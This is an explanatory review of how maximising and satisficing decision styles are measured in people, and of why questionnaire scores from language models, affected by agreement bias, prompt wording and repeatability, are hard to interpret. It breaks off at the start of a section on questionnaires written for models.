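# Measuring decision style and stopping behaviour in language model agents

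## What are maximising and satisficing, and how are they measured in people?

People maximise when they search for the best available option, and satisfice when they take the first option that meets a standard they set in advance. Psychologists consider a tendency towards one or the other a decision style, which is a habitual way of making decisions that should hold across situations. They measure it with questionnaires and with tasks that let people search for as long as they like. Researchers are now trying both methods on language models.

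A language model starts from a prompt, which contains the user's question and any instructions, and extends it one word or word fragment at a time until the answer is complete. At each step, the model computes a score for every possible next fragment and picks one at random. The probability of picking a fragment with score z is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the sampling temperature. When T is near zero, the model almost always picks the top-scoring fragment. At higher temperatures, the probabilities are more equal, and the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

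A language model agent is a model that acts in steps, using tools or a browser, until it ends the task. When a user asks an agent to find a hotel room, the agent also has to decide how many rooms to look at. Its search depth is the number of options or sources it examines before it stops searching, and its stopping rule is the condition under which it stops and chooses.

### Simon's satisficer

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisfice" to the study of choice in 1956. The economic theory of his day assumed that a chooser compares all the alternatives and takes the best. Cheek and Schwartz (2016), in *On the meaning and measurement of maximization*, summarise his objection that nobody can optimise as the theory requires, because people can process only so much information and the number of options may be unlimited. Simon wrote that organisms "adapt well enough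 to 'satisfice'; they do not, in general, 'optimize'". In 1958 he wrote that people satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize" (quoted in *Are maximizers really unhappy?*, Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse, 2008).

In one of Simon's examples, a person selling a house sets an acceptable price and sells to the first bidder who meets it. That price is the seller's aspiration level, the standard an option must meet for a satisficer to accept it. If the offers arrive in order with values x₁, x₂, x₃, …, and A is the aspiration level, the satisficer stops at the first offer for which xₙ ≥ A. A maximiser examines every offer, looking for the largest.

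How long a satisficer searches depends on A. If each offer independently has a chance p of reaching the aspiration level, and offers keep coming, the seller will see 1/p of them on average: five if one offer in five is good enough, a hundred if one in a hundred is. A long search is therefore no proof of maximising. The level can also move. Simon allowed for it to rise as the chooser meets better options, and a seller who gets no acceptable offer may lower it. (Economic theory offers a way to calculate where the standard ought to lie, the reservation value, which is the option value at which one more look is worth exactly what it costs.)

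A satisficer can also have a higher standard than a maximiser. Cheek and Schwartz illustrate this by extending the house example. Suppose the satisficer insists on at least $500,000, the maximiser wants the best offer available, and that offer is $475,000. The maximiser accepts it, and the satisficer takes the house off the market.

### The Maximization Scale

Simon used the term satisficing to describe how everybody chooses. In 2002 the psychologist Barry Schwartz and five colleagues treated it as a difference between people, proposing that some strive for the best choice while others are content with one that meets their standards. They assumed that people fall along a continuum, so "maximiser" and "satisficer" are shorthand for the two ends of a range of scores.

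To place people on that range, they wrote the Maximization Scale, a list of 13 statements about oneself. Respondents rate how far each statement applies to them, and the researcher adds up the ratings. A high total indicates a maximiser and a low total a satisficer. Some statements concern standards ("I never settle for second best"). Others concern the habit of checking for alternatives, such as flicking through television channels while trying to watch one programme, or trying other radio stations when the current one is fine. A third group concerns difficulty deciding ("I often find it difficult to shop for a gift for a friend"). A few don't fit neatly into any of these groups, such as one about fantasising about a different life and another about a fondness for ranked lists of films and athletes.

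Schwartz and his colleagues ran a principal components analysis, a technique that finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. The 13 statements fell into three groups, roughly the ones just described, but the researchers used only the total score in their four studies. High scorers reported more regret, perfectionism and depression, and less happiness, optimism and satisfaction with life. A later finding about college seniors looking for jobs caught the public's attention. Maximisers among them landed mean salaries about $7,500 higher than those of satisficers, according to Cheek and Schwartz's review, and maximisers have often been less satisfied with what they choose.

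### Reliability and validity

Such findings are meaningful only if the questionnaire is reliable and valid. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements agree. Validity is the degree to which a score reflects what the test is meant to measure. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, respondents might answer questions about gift shopping the same way every week, but their scores may reflect anxiety rather than maximising.

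Psychologists most often report reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which shows how well the items of one scale hang together in one sitting. For a scale of k items,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

If the answers to different items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. The more the answers move together, the more the total varies, and the closer alpha comes to 1. The usual minimum for research is .70. Alpha also rises with the number of items, so a long scale can reach an acceptable alpha even if its questions are only loosely related. Alpha doesn't measure whether a person would answer the same way next month.

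The Maximization Scale had an alpha of .71 in the original studies. Diab and colleagues cite a 2006 conference talk in which Highhouse and Diab reported an alpha of .58 among 319 undergraduates. By the standardised formula, an alpha of .58 over 13 items implies an average correlation between items of only about .10. The principal components analysis gave five factors where the theory required one, and the first accounted for 14% of the variance in the answers. More than half of the items correlated below .25 with the rest of the scale, a threshold that Diab and colleagues describe as the most liberal in use.

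Later samples gave slightly better results. In *Studies of the dimensionality, correlates, and meaning of measures*, Rim, Turner and colleagues (2011) tested well over a thousand students at Ohio State University. Factor analysis of their answers supported the three groups of items, which the literature now labels high standards, alternative search and decision difficulty. The three groups had alphas of .67, .65 and .69, and correlated so weakly with one another that Rim and colleagues advised against adding their scores together. In one analysis, high standards and decision difficulty were essentially unrelated.

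Rim and colleagues found a further defect using item response theory, which estimates how precisely a scale measures people at different levels of a trait. All the scales except the decision difficulty scale lose precision for people more than about one standard deviation above the mean, so they measure the strongest maximisers least precisely.

### Shorter, narrower and longer scales

Nenkov and colleagues proposed the first revision of the scale in 2008, after analysing the answers of more than 5,000 people. Their short form keeps six of the 13 statements, two for each group, and according to Cheek and Schwartz it performed better than the full scale. Nenkov and colleagues also argued for scoring the groups separately, because the groups predicted different things. Alternative search was associated with regret and lower satisfaction with life, and decision difficulty with regret, dissatisfaction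 and depression, while high standards were not associated with dissatisfaction or depression. A drawback of the short form is that only two statements measure search, one about car radios and one about keeping an eye out for a better job, and one of the two statements about difficulty concerns renting videos.

Diab and colleagues instead narrowed the concept. They defined maximising as a general tendency to pursue the best alternative, and thought a scale measuring it should therefore have a single factor. Their Maximizing Tendency Scale has nine statements, three of them from the 2002 scale. The new ones include "I am a maximizer" and "I will wait for the best option, no matter how long it takes". In a sample of 191 students, its alpha was .80, compared with .68 for the 2002 scale.

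The two scales correlated at only .48. High scorers on the 2002 scale were more indecisive, avoidant and neurotic, and less satisfied with life, but high scorers on the new scale were not, although they too were somewhat more prone to regret. Diab and colleagues concluded that maximisers had seemed unhappy largely because maximising had been measured poorly.

Turner, Rim and colleagues (2012), in *The Maximization Inventory*, started again from a pool of 104 statements, which they gave to 828 students and cut down to 34. Respondents rate each from 1 to 5 and receive three separate scores:

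- alternative search, 12 items ("I take the time to consider all alternatives before making a decision"), alpha .83;
- decision difficulty, 12 items ("I usually have a hard time making even simple decisions"), alpha .85;
- satisficing, 10 items ("At some point you need to make a decision about things"), alpha .73.

The satisficing score was new. Earlier scales had treated a satisficer as someone who disagrees with maximising statements. If the two styles are opposite ends of one dimension, a direct measure of satisficing should correlate strongly and negatively with alternative search. Turner and colleagues found a correlation of +.28 and concluded that satisficing is a separate dimension.

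The wording of the items offers a more mundane explanation. Even a determined maximiser could agree that "All decisions have pros and cons", or that life often has uncertainty. Cheek and Schwartz object that several of the statements measure tolerance of uncertainty or the ability to make the best of things. They prefer a short satisficing scale from a 2015 inventory by Misuraca and colleagues, which includes a plain statement of Simon's rule, "In choosing between alternatives, I stop at the first that works for me." Also, agreeing with almost every statement in the Maximization Inventory raises the respondent's score, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read will score high on both search and satisficing. On the two older scales, where agreeing with every statement counts towards maximising, the same people will score as maximisers.

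| Sample | Alpha, Maximization Scale (13 items) | Alpha, Maximizing Tendency Scale (9 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Original studies, 2002 | .71 | – |
| Highhouse and Diab, 319 students | .58 | – |
| Diab and colleagues, 191 students | .68 | .80 |
| Rim and colleagues, first study | .74 | .80 |
| Rim and colleagues, second study | .66 | .80 |
| Turner and colleagues, 180 students | .76 | .84 |

The General Decision-Making Style questionnaire (GDMS), which Scott and Bruce published in 1995, predates all of these and has a wider scope. It has 25 statements, which respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and it yields five scores in place of one. UBC Sauder's *General Decision Making Style (GDMS)*, a reference page from the business school of the University of British Columbia, gives the definitions and sample items:

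| Style | What it emphasises | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Thorough search and logical evaluation | "I make decisions in a logical and systematic way." |
| Avoidant | Postponing and avoiding decisions | "I avoid making important decisions until the pressure is on." |
| Dependent | Advice and direction from others | "I rarely make important decisions without consulting other people." |
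| Intuitive | Hunches and feelings | "When I make decisions, I tend to rely on my intuition." |
| Spontaneous | Getting the decision over with quickly | "I generally make snap decisions." |

None of the five styles is satisficing. The spontaneous style is the closest, but a satisficer with a high aspiration level may search for weeks. The rational style resembles maximising in its definition, which includes a thorough search for alternatives. But Cheek and Schwartz point out that most of its items are about thinking carefully, which a person can do with only two options. One exception is "I explore all of my options before making a decision", which UBC Sauder lists as an item missing from the 1995 article.

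The scores are somewhat related to how well people decide. In a study by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, the rational style correlated at .22 with a test of decision-making competence, and the spontaneous style at −.29. But the scores should be read with caution, because UBC Sauder also reports that military officers who scored higher on social desirability, the wish to make a good impression, described themselves in slightly more flattering terms, as more rational (.20) and less avoidant, intuitive and spontaneous.

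### Do high standards count as maximising?

By 2016, researchers had published 11 measures of maximising. Cheek and Schwartz were fairly confident that many of these were statistically adequate, but they worried about validity because the scales' developers disagreed about what they were measuring. The sharpest disagreement was over whether high standards are part of maximising.

Diab and colleagues treated the pursuit of the best as central to maximising and left out decision difficulty. In 2015, Dalal and colleagues narrowed the concept further. They cut the Maximizing Tendency Scale to seven items by dropping the two most related to looking for alternatives, and defined maximisers as people unwilling to lower their standards. Rim, Turner and their co-authors, by contrast, argued that maximising includes search and difficulty but not high standards.

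Part of their case is that the nine-item Maximizing Tendency Scale correlated at .89 with the high-standards items of the 2002 scale but at only .29 with the search items. The .89 is partly due to overlap, because all three high-standards items appear on both scales. Still, the Maximizing Tendency Scale seems to measure little about search. It was also designed to have a single factor, but a one-factor model did not fit it in samples of more than 700 students.

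The stronger evidence is behavioural. Rim and colleagues showed 140 students pairs of unlabelled card decks on a screen. Each deck paid out points according to a hidden distribution. The students could draw as many practice cards as they liked before choosing which deck to play for points, and the top 5% of scorers would receive $50. After five such gambles, they filled in the questionnaires. Among the 124 students included in the analysis, the number of draws correlated with alternative search (.32) and decision difficulty (.28). Its correlations with high standards (.09) and the Maximizing Tendency Scale (.05) did not differ reliably from zero.

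Diab and colleagues had reported the reverse after asking students about past decisions, such as how many cars they had looked at before buying one and how many days they had spent looking for a flat. The answers correlated at .21 with the Maximizing Tendency Scale and at .08 with the 2002 scale. But the answers relied on memory, and people who think of themselves as maximisers may remember their searches as longer than they were. The card experiment is the better test of search depth because it counted draws as they happened, although it was a single task with student volunteers and free draws. Even the highest correlation in the two studies, .32 in the card experiment, is modest and corresponds to about 10% of the variation in the number of draws.

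### Goal and strategy

Cheek and Schwartz respond to the dispute by separating the maximisation goal, which is wanting the best option, from the maximisation strategy, which is seeking out many alternatives and comparing them. They define a maximiser as someone who uses the strategy to pursue the goal, so having only one of the two is not enough.

Cheek and Schwartz define the goal of maximising as wanting the best, which is different from having high standards. A satisficer's standard may be as high as any maximiser's, but the satisficer stops once an option meets it, while the maximiser may go on looking. Cheek and Schwartz rejected Dalal's definition on this ground.

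It also removes decision difficulty from the definition. A maximiser would find it easy to choose among three options if one beat the other two on every count. Difficulty and regret may follow from maximising (fear of regret may also cause it), so a scale that includes them cannot test whether maximising makes people miserable. This is a considerable concession from Schwartz, the lead author of the 2002 scale, which has four items about difficulty.

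Cheek and Schwartz recommend measuring the goal with Dalal's seven-item scale and, tentatively, the strategy with the alternative search scale of the Maximization Inventory. Neither is a perfect match. Dalal and colleagues built their scale around the idea of high standards that Cheek and Schwartz reject. The search scale includes the statement "I usually continue to search for an item until it reaches my expectations", which Cheek and Schwartz single out as doubtful. Read literally, this statement describes a satisficer with an aspiration level.

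An invented example shows how the choice of scale can affect the result. Vera needs a washing machine and wants the best one on the market. She opens a consumer magazine's comparative test and orders the top-ranked machine, which takes her ten minutes in all. She shops for most things this way. Suppose she fills in three of the scales, rating every statement from 1 to 5.

On the Maximizing Tendency Scale, she gives a 5 to five of the nine statements, including "I never settle", a 4 to two more, and a 2 to the two about knowing or imagining all the options. On the alternative search scale, she gives a 1 to the statements about visiting many shops, spending hours on a purchase and reading the whole menu in a restaurant, but agrees with a few about not giving up until an item meets her criteria. On the short form of the Maximization Scale, she says she has the highest standards, does not change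 the station on the car radio, and has no trouble buying gifts.

| Scale | Vera's total | Possible range | Midpoint | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing Tendency Scale (9 items) | 37 | 9–45 | 27 | Clear maximiser |
| Alternative search, Maximization Inventory (12 items) | 27 | 12–60 | 36 | Not a maximiser |
| Short form, all six items added up | 15 | 6–30 | 18 | Slightly below the middle |

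Vera has the goal of maximising but doesn't use the strategy, so she scores high on a scale that measures the goal, low on one that measures the strategy, and near the middle on one that combines them. By Cheek and Schwartz's definition, she is not a maximiser. They mention a very similar case, a buyer who simply takes the highest-rated product in *Consumer Reports*.

In Turner and colleagues' sample of 180 students, the Maximizing Tendency Scale and the alternative search scale correlated at .38. If both scores follow a bell curve, nearly four in ten people would score above the median on one scale and below it on the other.

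### One style or several?

All these questionnaires are based on the assumption that a person has one level of maximising, except the GDMS, which sorts people into styles of a different kind. Schwartz has doubted that this is true of himself, writing that he maximises when it comes to food but not when he shops or invests.

*Maximize when valuable* (Zhu, Wang and Xie, 2022) tested the assumption with a 29-item scale covering six domains: relationships, study, food, health, clothing and travel. Among 315 students, correlations between domain scores ranged from .18 (food and study) to .68 (clothing and travel) and averaged .44. All the correlations were positive, so the answers partly reflect a general tendency, but a student's food score gave almost no indication of their study score.

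Their explanation is that people maximise where they care about the outcome. In a second study, with 162 students, maximising in clothing correlated at .74 with the value a student placed on clothes and at .14 with the value placed on study. Maximising in study correlated at .79 with the value placed on study and at .12 with the value placed on clothes. These figures probably overstate the link between maximising and caring, because both sets of answers came from the same questionnaire, and a person who has just agreed that nice clothes matter is likely to agree that choosing them well matters too.

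A third study therefore measured behaviour as well. Zhu and colleagues asked 106 students to pick sights for a seven-day trip to New Zealand from a travel website, without sorting or filtering the list, and timed how long they browsed. Browsing time correlated at .31 with self-reported maximising in travel, about the same as in the card experiment. Browsing time also correlated at .36 with how much students valued travel, but its correlation with how much they valued study (.17) was not statistically significant.

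Zhu and colleagues also review other work that found a stronger general component. One study asked about 29 situations, from consumer goods to life decisions, and people with high general scores reported maximising in most of them. Zhu and colleagues accept this finding, and their own data also contained a general factor too large to ignore.

Whether people maximise depends on the setting as well as the domain. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments in which maximisers stopped behaving like maximisers when they chose in private, and satisficers became more inclined to maximise when they chose for someone else. In 2014, Ma and Roese induced a "maximising mind-set" in people with a preliminary task unrelated to shopping. These people then felt more regret about the products they chose and were more likely to return or exchange them.

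## What happens when language models fill in decision-style questionnaires?

Researchers have given language models the GDMS, a 25-statement questionnaire that scores people on five decision styles. Nobody seems to have published a Maximization Scale score for a model answering as itself, though the scale appears in a dataset of human answers that researchers use to build simulated people.

### The GDMS as a test of rationality

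*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes the GDMS in a large battery of questionnaires, reasoning tests and games. The battery was given to 20 models from 2022 to 2024, including GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, so the results are for models that are now old. The prompts open with "Please act like a participant in this survey".

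Every model tested scored as more rational than the human average. Most, especially the newer ones, also scored as avoidant, dependent and spontaneous. All except the Qwen models scored as less intuitive than people. It is hard to imagine one person with this profile, because they would work through choices systematically, put them off until the last minute and also make snap decisions.

Zhou and colleagues count a high rational score as a sign of rationality, which is questionable even for people. The rational style includes a thorough search for alternatives, and someone who explores every option before buying a pencil is over-searching, which means continuing to search after it has stopped being worthwhile. (Zhou and colleagues' rule for the other four styles probably contains a slip, because it equates lower scores on them with less rationality.)

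The same battery contains a second self-report scale, the Rational-Experiential Inventory, which scores analytical thinking and reliance on intuition separately. On a range from 0 to 1, people average 0.60 for analytical thinking, while GPT-4o scored 0.86, DeepSeek V3 0.96 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 1.00. Every model except GPT-4 scored above the human average for intuition on the inventory, but most models scored below it on the GDMS. Some of this difference may come from the human averages, which Zhou and colleagues took from different published studies. But if both scales measured a property of the models, each model should at least fall on the same side of the human average on both.

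### Simulated people

In the other two cases, the model answers as somebody else. For *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote persona prompts, which tell a model to answer as a described person. They matched the personas' age, sex, education and income to those of participants in earlier human studies. The simulated people then filled in a questionnaire about computer security habits and five companion questionnaires, including the GDMS.

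Li and colleagues wanted to know whether security habits correlate with decision style in the simulation as they do in people. If r is the simulated correlation and r* the published human one, the score is

100 × (1 − |r − r*| / 0.5), with a minimum of 0.

For example, if the human correlation is .45 and the simulated one is .30, the simulation scores 70. When a test involves several correlations, the formula uses the average of their errors.

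The twelve models averaged between 50 and 64 over the benchmark's 30 tests, most of which don't involve the GDMS. Even a high score on the GDMS test would be weak evidence about decision style. If every simulated person rated themselves a point too rational, the correlations, and therefore the score, would stay the same. A weak human correlation also makes it easier to score well. If decision style and security habits correlate at .20 in humans, a model whose simulated people show no correlation between them still scores 60.

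*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions, includes a six-item short form of the Maximization Scale, answered on a five-point scale. A statement about finding clothes replaces the original short form's statement about renting videos. Researchers use the dataset to build digital twins, which are models prompted with one person's data and asked to answer as that person.

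Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, list the scale among the external measures against which they check the twins' personality scores. The row for the scale in their supplementary tables gives its correlations with the Big Five personality traits:

| Trait | Correlation with the short Maximization Scale |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | −.025 |
| Agreeableness | −.084 |
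| Conscientiousness | −.067 |
| Openness | .079 |
| Neuroticism | .144 |

The twins answered personality statements in this part of the study, so the row appears to describe the real people, as a benchmark for the twins. It is not a maximising score for any model, but it suggests that simulating a maximiser from a personality profile would be hard. The largest correlation accounts for about 2% of the variation in maximising, and all five traits together account for about 4% if they are unrelated to one another.

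Zhang and Ma also found that twins reproduced a person's profile, the pattern of high and low answers across statements, better than they reproduced differences between people on a single statement. A twin can match a person's profile well just by agreeing with the statements that most people agree with, but researchers need the differences between people to tell maximisers from satisficers. The twins' answers also varied less than human answers. In one of the two personality inventories, more than half of the statements carried a different weight in the twins' trait scores than in people's, so the same score could mean different things for a person and for their twin.

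Zhang and Ma also report that every model "maximised" in a probability-matching task, compared with 30% of people, but here the word means always guessing the likelier outcome, which gives the most correct guesses on average. Suppose a player must guess the colour of each roll of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Always guessing green is right 67% of the time. Guessing green on two-thirds of the rolls, to match the odds, is right only (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9 of the time, or 56%. The player already knows the odds and has no further options to look for, so the task doesn't show how long anyone would search.

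### What a score has to prove

Zhou and colleagues make claims about models, whereas Li and colleagues and Zhang and Ma use models as stand-ins for people. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, argues that the evidence a study needs depends on what it claims. Psychologists who use a model to sort interview transcripts by topic need only show that the sorting is accurate and repeatable. A study that claims the model itself has a trait must show that the score means what its label implies. A study that claims to simulate people must also show that the model's results match human data and that the match holds across different prompts and tasks. Lin demands the most evidence from studies that use a model to explain human thought, because they must show that the model's internal processes are informative about human ones.

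Lin calls this a dual-validity framework because it combines two traditions. In psychometrics, researchers establish what a score means with evidence from the content of the items, the process that produces the answers, the correlations among those answers, the score's relation to other measures, and the consequences of using the test. In the causal tradition, researchers judge what an experiment can prove by checking whether the manipulation caused the change, whether the effect would hold elsewhere, whether the manipulation and the outcome represent the intended concepts, and whether the statistics are sound.

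Model studies need both because the same answer often serves as a measurement and as the result of an experiment. Suppose a researcher gives a model the Maximization Scale, then gives it the scale again with an instruction to be thorough, and the total score rises. The instruction may have made the model search longer, or it may only have made the model more likely to agree with statements about high standards. The experiment shows that the instruction changed the answers, but not that the score measures a tendency to search.

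Lin also adopts a stricter condition from Borsboom and colleagues (2004), that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in whatever is being tested and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score.

### Car radios, clothes and relationships

Searches up to October 2026 found no published study that gave the Maximization Scale to a model with no persona. Such a study could follow the procedure in *Who is ChatGPT?* (2023). The prompt tells the model that it is a helpful assistant who can reply only with numbers in the permitted range, then lists the statements in shuffled order. The model completes each questionnaire ten times, and the researchers compare its average with published human averages.

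Lin warns against treating repeated runs of one model as if they were separate people. Averaging a thousand runs makes the result look far more certain than it is when it is used to describe anything beyond that model and prompt.

A prompt that doesn't describe a person still gives the model a role, such as "helpful assistant" or the survey participant in Zhou and colleagues' prompts. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), a study of how prompts affect psychological scores, compares several more instructions. One tells the model that it is taking part in a psychological evaluation and asks how much a statement applies to it. Another only asks how much it agrees. A model could reasonably agree that good clothes are hard to find, even if having trouble finding them doesn't apply to it at all.

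Many statements in the Maximization Scale describe experiences that a language model has not had, such as watching television, listening to a car radio and shopping for gifts. Another compares relationships to clothes that a person tries on until something fits perfectly, but a model has no past relationships on which to base an answer. Each statement still requires a numerical rating, and a model will usually give one.

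Yuan, Che and colleagues (2024), in *The high dimensional psychological profile and cultural bias of ChatGPT*, gave ChatGPT 44 questionnaires and compared its scores with human norms. ChatGPT scored higher than people on personal, work-related and client-related burnout, but also on positive experience of work. It scored higher on both happiness and psychological distress. Yuan and colleagues interpreted the burnout scores as a possible inclination towards work fatigue. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT has no job to describe and gave each statement an answer that sounded plausible on its own. They do not discuss a maximising score. The closest result they discuss is for perfectionism, on which ChatGPT also scored higher than people.

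A model's score on a questionnaire could arise in several ways. The model may continue the text as a typical respondent would, in which case its score should fall near the human average. It may describe the careful, thorough assistant it was trained to be, which would push its score towards whatever suits an assistant. Its training data may also have included the questionnaire, along with articles explaining what each answer indicates. Lin notes that models can give coherent answers to familiar inventories, and that this coherence can disappear when the wording differs from that in the training data.

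Zhou and colleagues checked for this kind of contamination by changing names and numbers in three of their reasoning tests, and most scores barely changed. GPT-4o scored 0.882 on both versions. The check did not include the GDMS or any other self-report scale, where the risk is different. Self-report statements have no correct answer to memorise, but a model can learn to associate a statement, such as "I never settle for second best", with the kind of person who agrees with it.

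Some statements fit a model better, such as "I explore all of my options before making a decision", which could describe an agent that searches for hotel rooms. But a model that fills in a form in a new conversation normally has no record of its earlier searches, so it can't count them. Lin recommends developing computational analogues, which redefine a concept to suit how a model works but keep its role in a theory. For maximising, this would probably mean dropping the statements about struggle and fantasy and defining the trait by how an agent searches.

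### Agreement and other response biases

Answers may also depend on features of a questionnaire unrelated to its subject. Lin reports that models have agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". He attributes this partly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards the responses human raters prefer, because raters tend to like agreement.

Scales of maximising offer little protection against this. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5, "agree", to everything:

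| Scale | Total | Midpoint | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Maximization Scale (6 items) | 24 | 18 | Maximiser |
| Maximizing Tendency Scale (9 items) | 36 | 27 | Maximiser |
| Alternative search, Maximization Inventory (12 items) | 48 | 36 | Searches widely |
| Satisficing, Maximization Inventory (10 items) | 40 | 30 | Satisficer |
| GDMS, each of the five styles (5 items) | 20 | 15 | High on all five styles |

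Some respondents tend to agree with statements whatever they say. Test designers usually guard against this with reverse-keyed items, which count towards the trait when the respondent disagrees. If someone agrees with both "I enjoy new ideas" and "I usually resist new ideas", the two answers cancel out. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models that stand in for survey respondents, found that every model it tested separated forward and reverse-keyed statements less sharply than people do. On "I usually resist new ideas", people averaged 1.86 and a model called Microsoft-Decision-1 averaged 3.86. That model answered most negated statements as if they were positive. The models tested are recent, so the problem isn't limited to older ones. Researchers can detect it with reverse-keyed items, but a model that overlooks the reversal will get a distorted score on them. The GDMS and the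 two older maximising scales have no such items, so researchers can't use them to detect the problem.

The audit also found that models avoid the ends of the scale. People chose an extreme answer 27% of the time, compared with 2.4% for gpt-5.4-mini and at most 19.6% for the specialised "decision models". Every model used the midpoint at least as often as people did. On a maximising scale, this would pull the scores of strong maximisers and strong satisficers towards the middle, which could make real differences between models look smaller.

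A bias towards socially desirable answers is harder to separate from an honest self-description. Yuan and colleagues found that ChatGPT scored higher than people on social desirability. Among military officers, higher social desirability was associated with slightly more flattering answers to the GDMS. This bias could therefore explain why models scored as rational in Zhou and colleagues' results, but not why most of them also scored as avoidant and spontaneous. A tendency to agree with items in general would explain those two results, but not the low intuitive scores. Perhaps both biases affect the answers, together with a learned idea that machines don't have hunches, but the GDMS scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

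If a model chose the answers that sound best for an assistant, it could score higher on the Maximization Scale's items about high standards and lower on its items about difficulty making decisions. These shifts could cancel out, leaving an unremarkable total.

The labels on the answers also affect what models choose. Lin describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which models chose between two outcomes of a moral dilemma. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. Personality profiles have also changed when researchers replaced numbered answers with lettered ones or reversed their order.

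The order of the statements affects some models more than others. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to seven models, the newest from 2024, and kept the earlier questions and answers in the conversation. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo had stable profiles whether the statements came in random order, grouped by trait or in rotation. The profiles of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B shifted considerably, especially when the statements were grouped by trait. Shuffling the statements between runs, as *Who is ChatGPT?* does, averages out this effect, but the average may hide large differences between orders.

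### Do the scores repeat?

Sandhan and colleagues also measured repeatability. They ran a 120-statement personality inventory three times under each condition and counted the statements that received the same score in all three runs. In the figures below, the models answered each statement in a separate conversation. The first column shows the results when all three runs used an identical prompt. Each of the other columns shows the results when the three runs used different versions of one part of the prompt. The sampling temperature was zero throughout.

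| Model | Identical prompt | Answers reordered | Answers reworded | Instructions changed | Statements paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 87% | 12% | 12% | 26% | 72% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84% | 45% | 69% | 53% | 54% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 100% | 37% | 59% | 46% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 24% | 25% | 26% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 8% | 39% | 39% | 55% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 33% | 49% | 13% | 47% |
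| Llama-3.1-405B | 93% | 54% | 62% | 43% | 54% |

Three random choices among five answers all match 4% of the time, so Llama-3.1-8B did only slightly better than chance when the order of the answers changed. The count is strict because it treats a move from 4 to 5 as a disagreement, and trait scores are steadier than single answers because they average over many statements. Even so, the table shows that the first column proves little.

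The reason lies in how a model chooses its words. Suppose that, for some statement, the answer "4" has a probability of 51% at a temperature of 1 and "2" has 49%. Three runs will then agree only about 25% of the time. At a temperature of 0.01, the same tiny advantage gives "4" a probability of about 98%, and three runs agree about 95% of the time. At zero the model always picks "4". The near-tie is still there, and a trivial change in the prompt can tip it the other way. When a person gives the same answer a month later, despite a different mood and a fading memory of the first test, the agreement shows that something has lasted. An identical computation that returns an identical result shows much less. (The GPT models fell short of 100% because OpenAI's service isn't fully deterministic even at zero.)

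Researchers cannot calculate Cronbach's alpha from identical runs, because the total scores don't vary. They have to create variation, for instance by comparing many models or personas, and the resulting alpha describes that set of models or personas. It may also be misleadingly high. If some models agree with every item more readily than others do, answers to the items will be correlated across models, and a scale that measures only this tendency to agree will look reliable.

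Low reliability also limits how well a score can predict other measures. As Lin explains, the observed correlation between a test and anything else can't exceed the square root of the test's reliability. With a reliability of .40, the highest possible correlation is about .63, even if the underlying relationship is perfect.

Keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation can make a model's answers more or less consistent. When Sandhan and colleagues did this, GPT-4-Turbo's agreement across reordered answers rose from 45% to 91%, but its agreement across changed instructions fell from 53% to 33%. The personality profiles of both GPT models also differed greatly from those they had shown when each statement came in a separate conversation.

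Sandhan and colleagues also tested how much earlier answers affect later ones by falsifying the history so that every previous answer was neutral. The models had originally chosen the neutral option only two or three times in 120 statements. With the falsified history, the GPT models chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B chose it every time. This shows only that the GPT models copied the history less than the other two did, though Sandhan and colleagues conclude that the GPT models rely partly on an intrinsic personality. Lin is more cautious and treats consistency within a conversation as a property of the text, because each answer becomes part of the input for the next.

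Sandhan and colleagues nevertheless prefer to keep the history, because models are normally used in conversations. They also found that keeping it brought models playing fictional characters slightly closer to human ratings of those characters. On their index of agreement with the human ratings, GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 67.9 to 68.7, while random answers scored 67.4. On a maximising scale, one early "strongly agree" could set the pattern for the remaining answers. Presenting each statement in a new conversation removes that influence, but it also removes the history an agent would normally have.

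Finally, companies update their models, sometimes without notice and under the same name, and an update can change the answers to an unchanged prompt. Lin concludes that evidence of reliability for one version doesn't carry over to the next. He does cite a study in which GPT-3.5-Turbo's personality scores stayed stable for about four months across two versions, but the researchers could only establish that by testing again. The GDMS scores that Zhou and colleagues obtained from GPT-4o apply to its August 2024 version and can't replace a test of a model released in 2026.

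## Do a model's answers about itself predict what it does?

A model's questionnaire score could be useless for predicting how the model acts, even if the score is the same every time. A model that agrees with "I will wait for the best option" may book the first hotel room it finds when it works as an agent. Psychologists check for this by comparing scores with a criterion, an independent measure of the behaviour that the scores should predict. In Rim and colleagues' card experiment, the criterion was the number of practice cards each student drew.

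Three studies from 2026 compare what language models say about themselves with what they do. They measured traits such as caution, impulsiveness and risk-taking. None measured maximising or counted how many options a model examined before choosing, so the results apply to decision style only by analogy.

### A questionnaire written for language models

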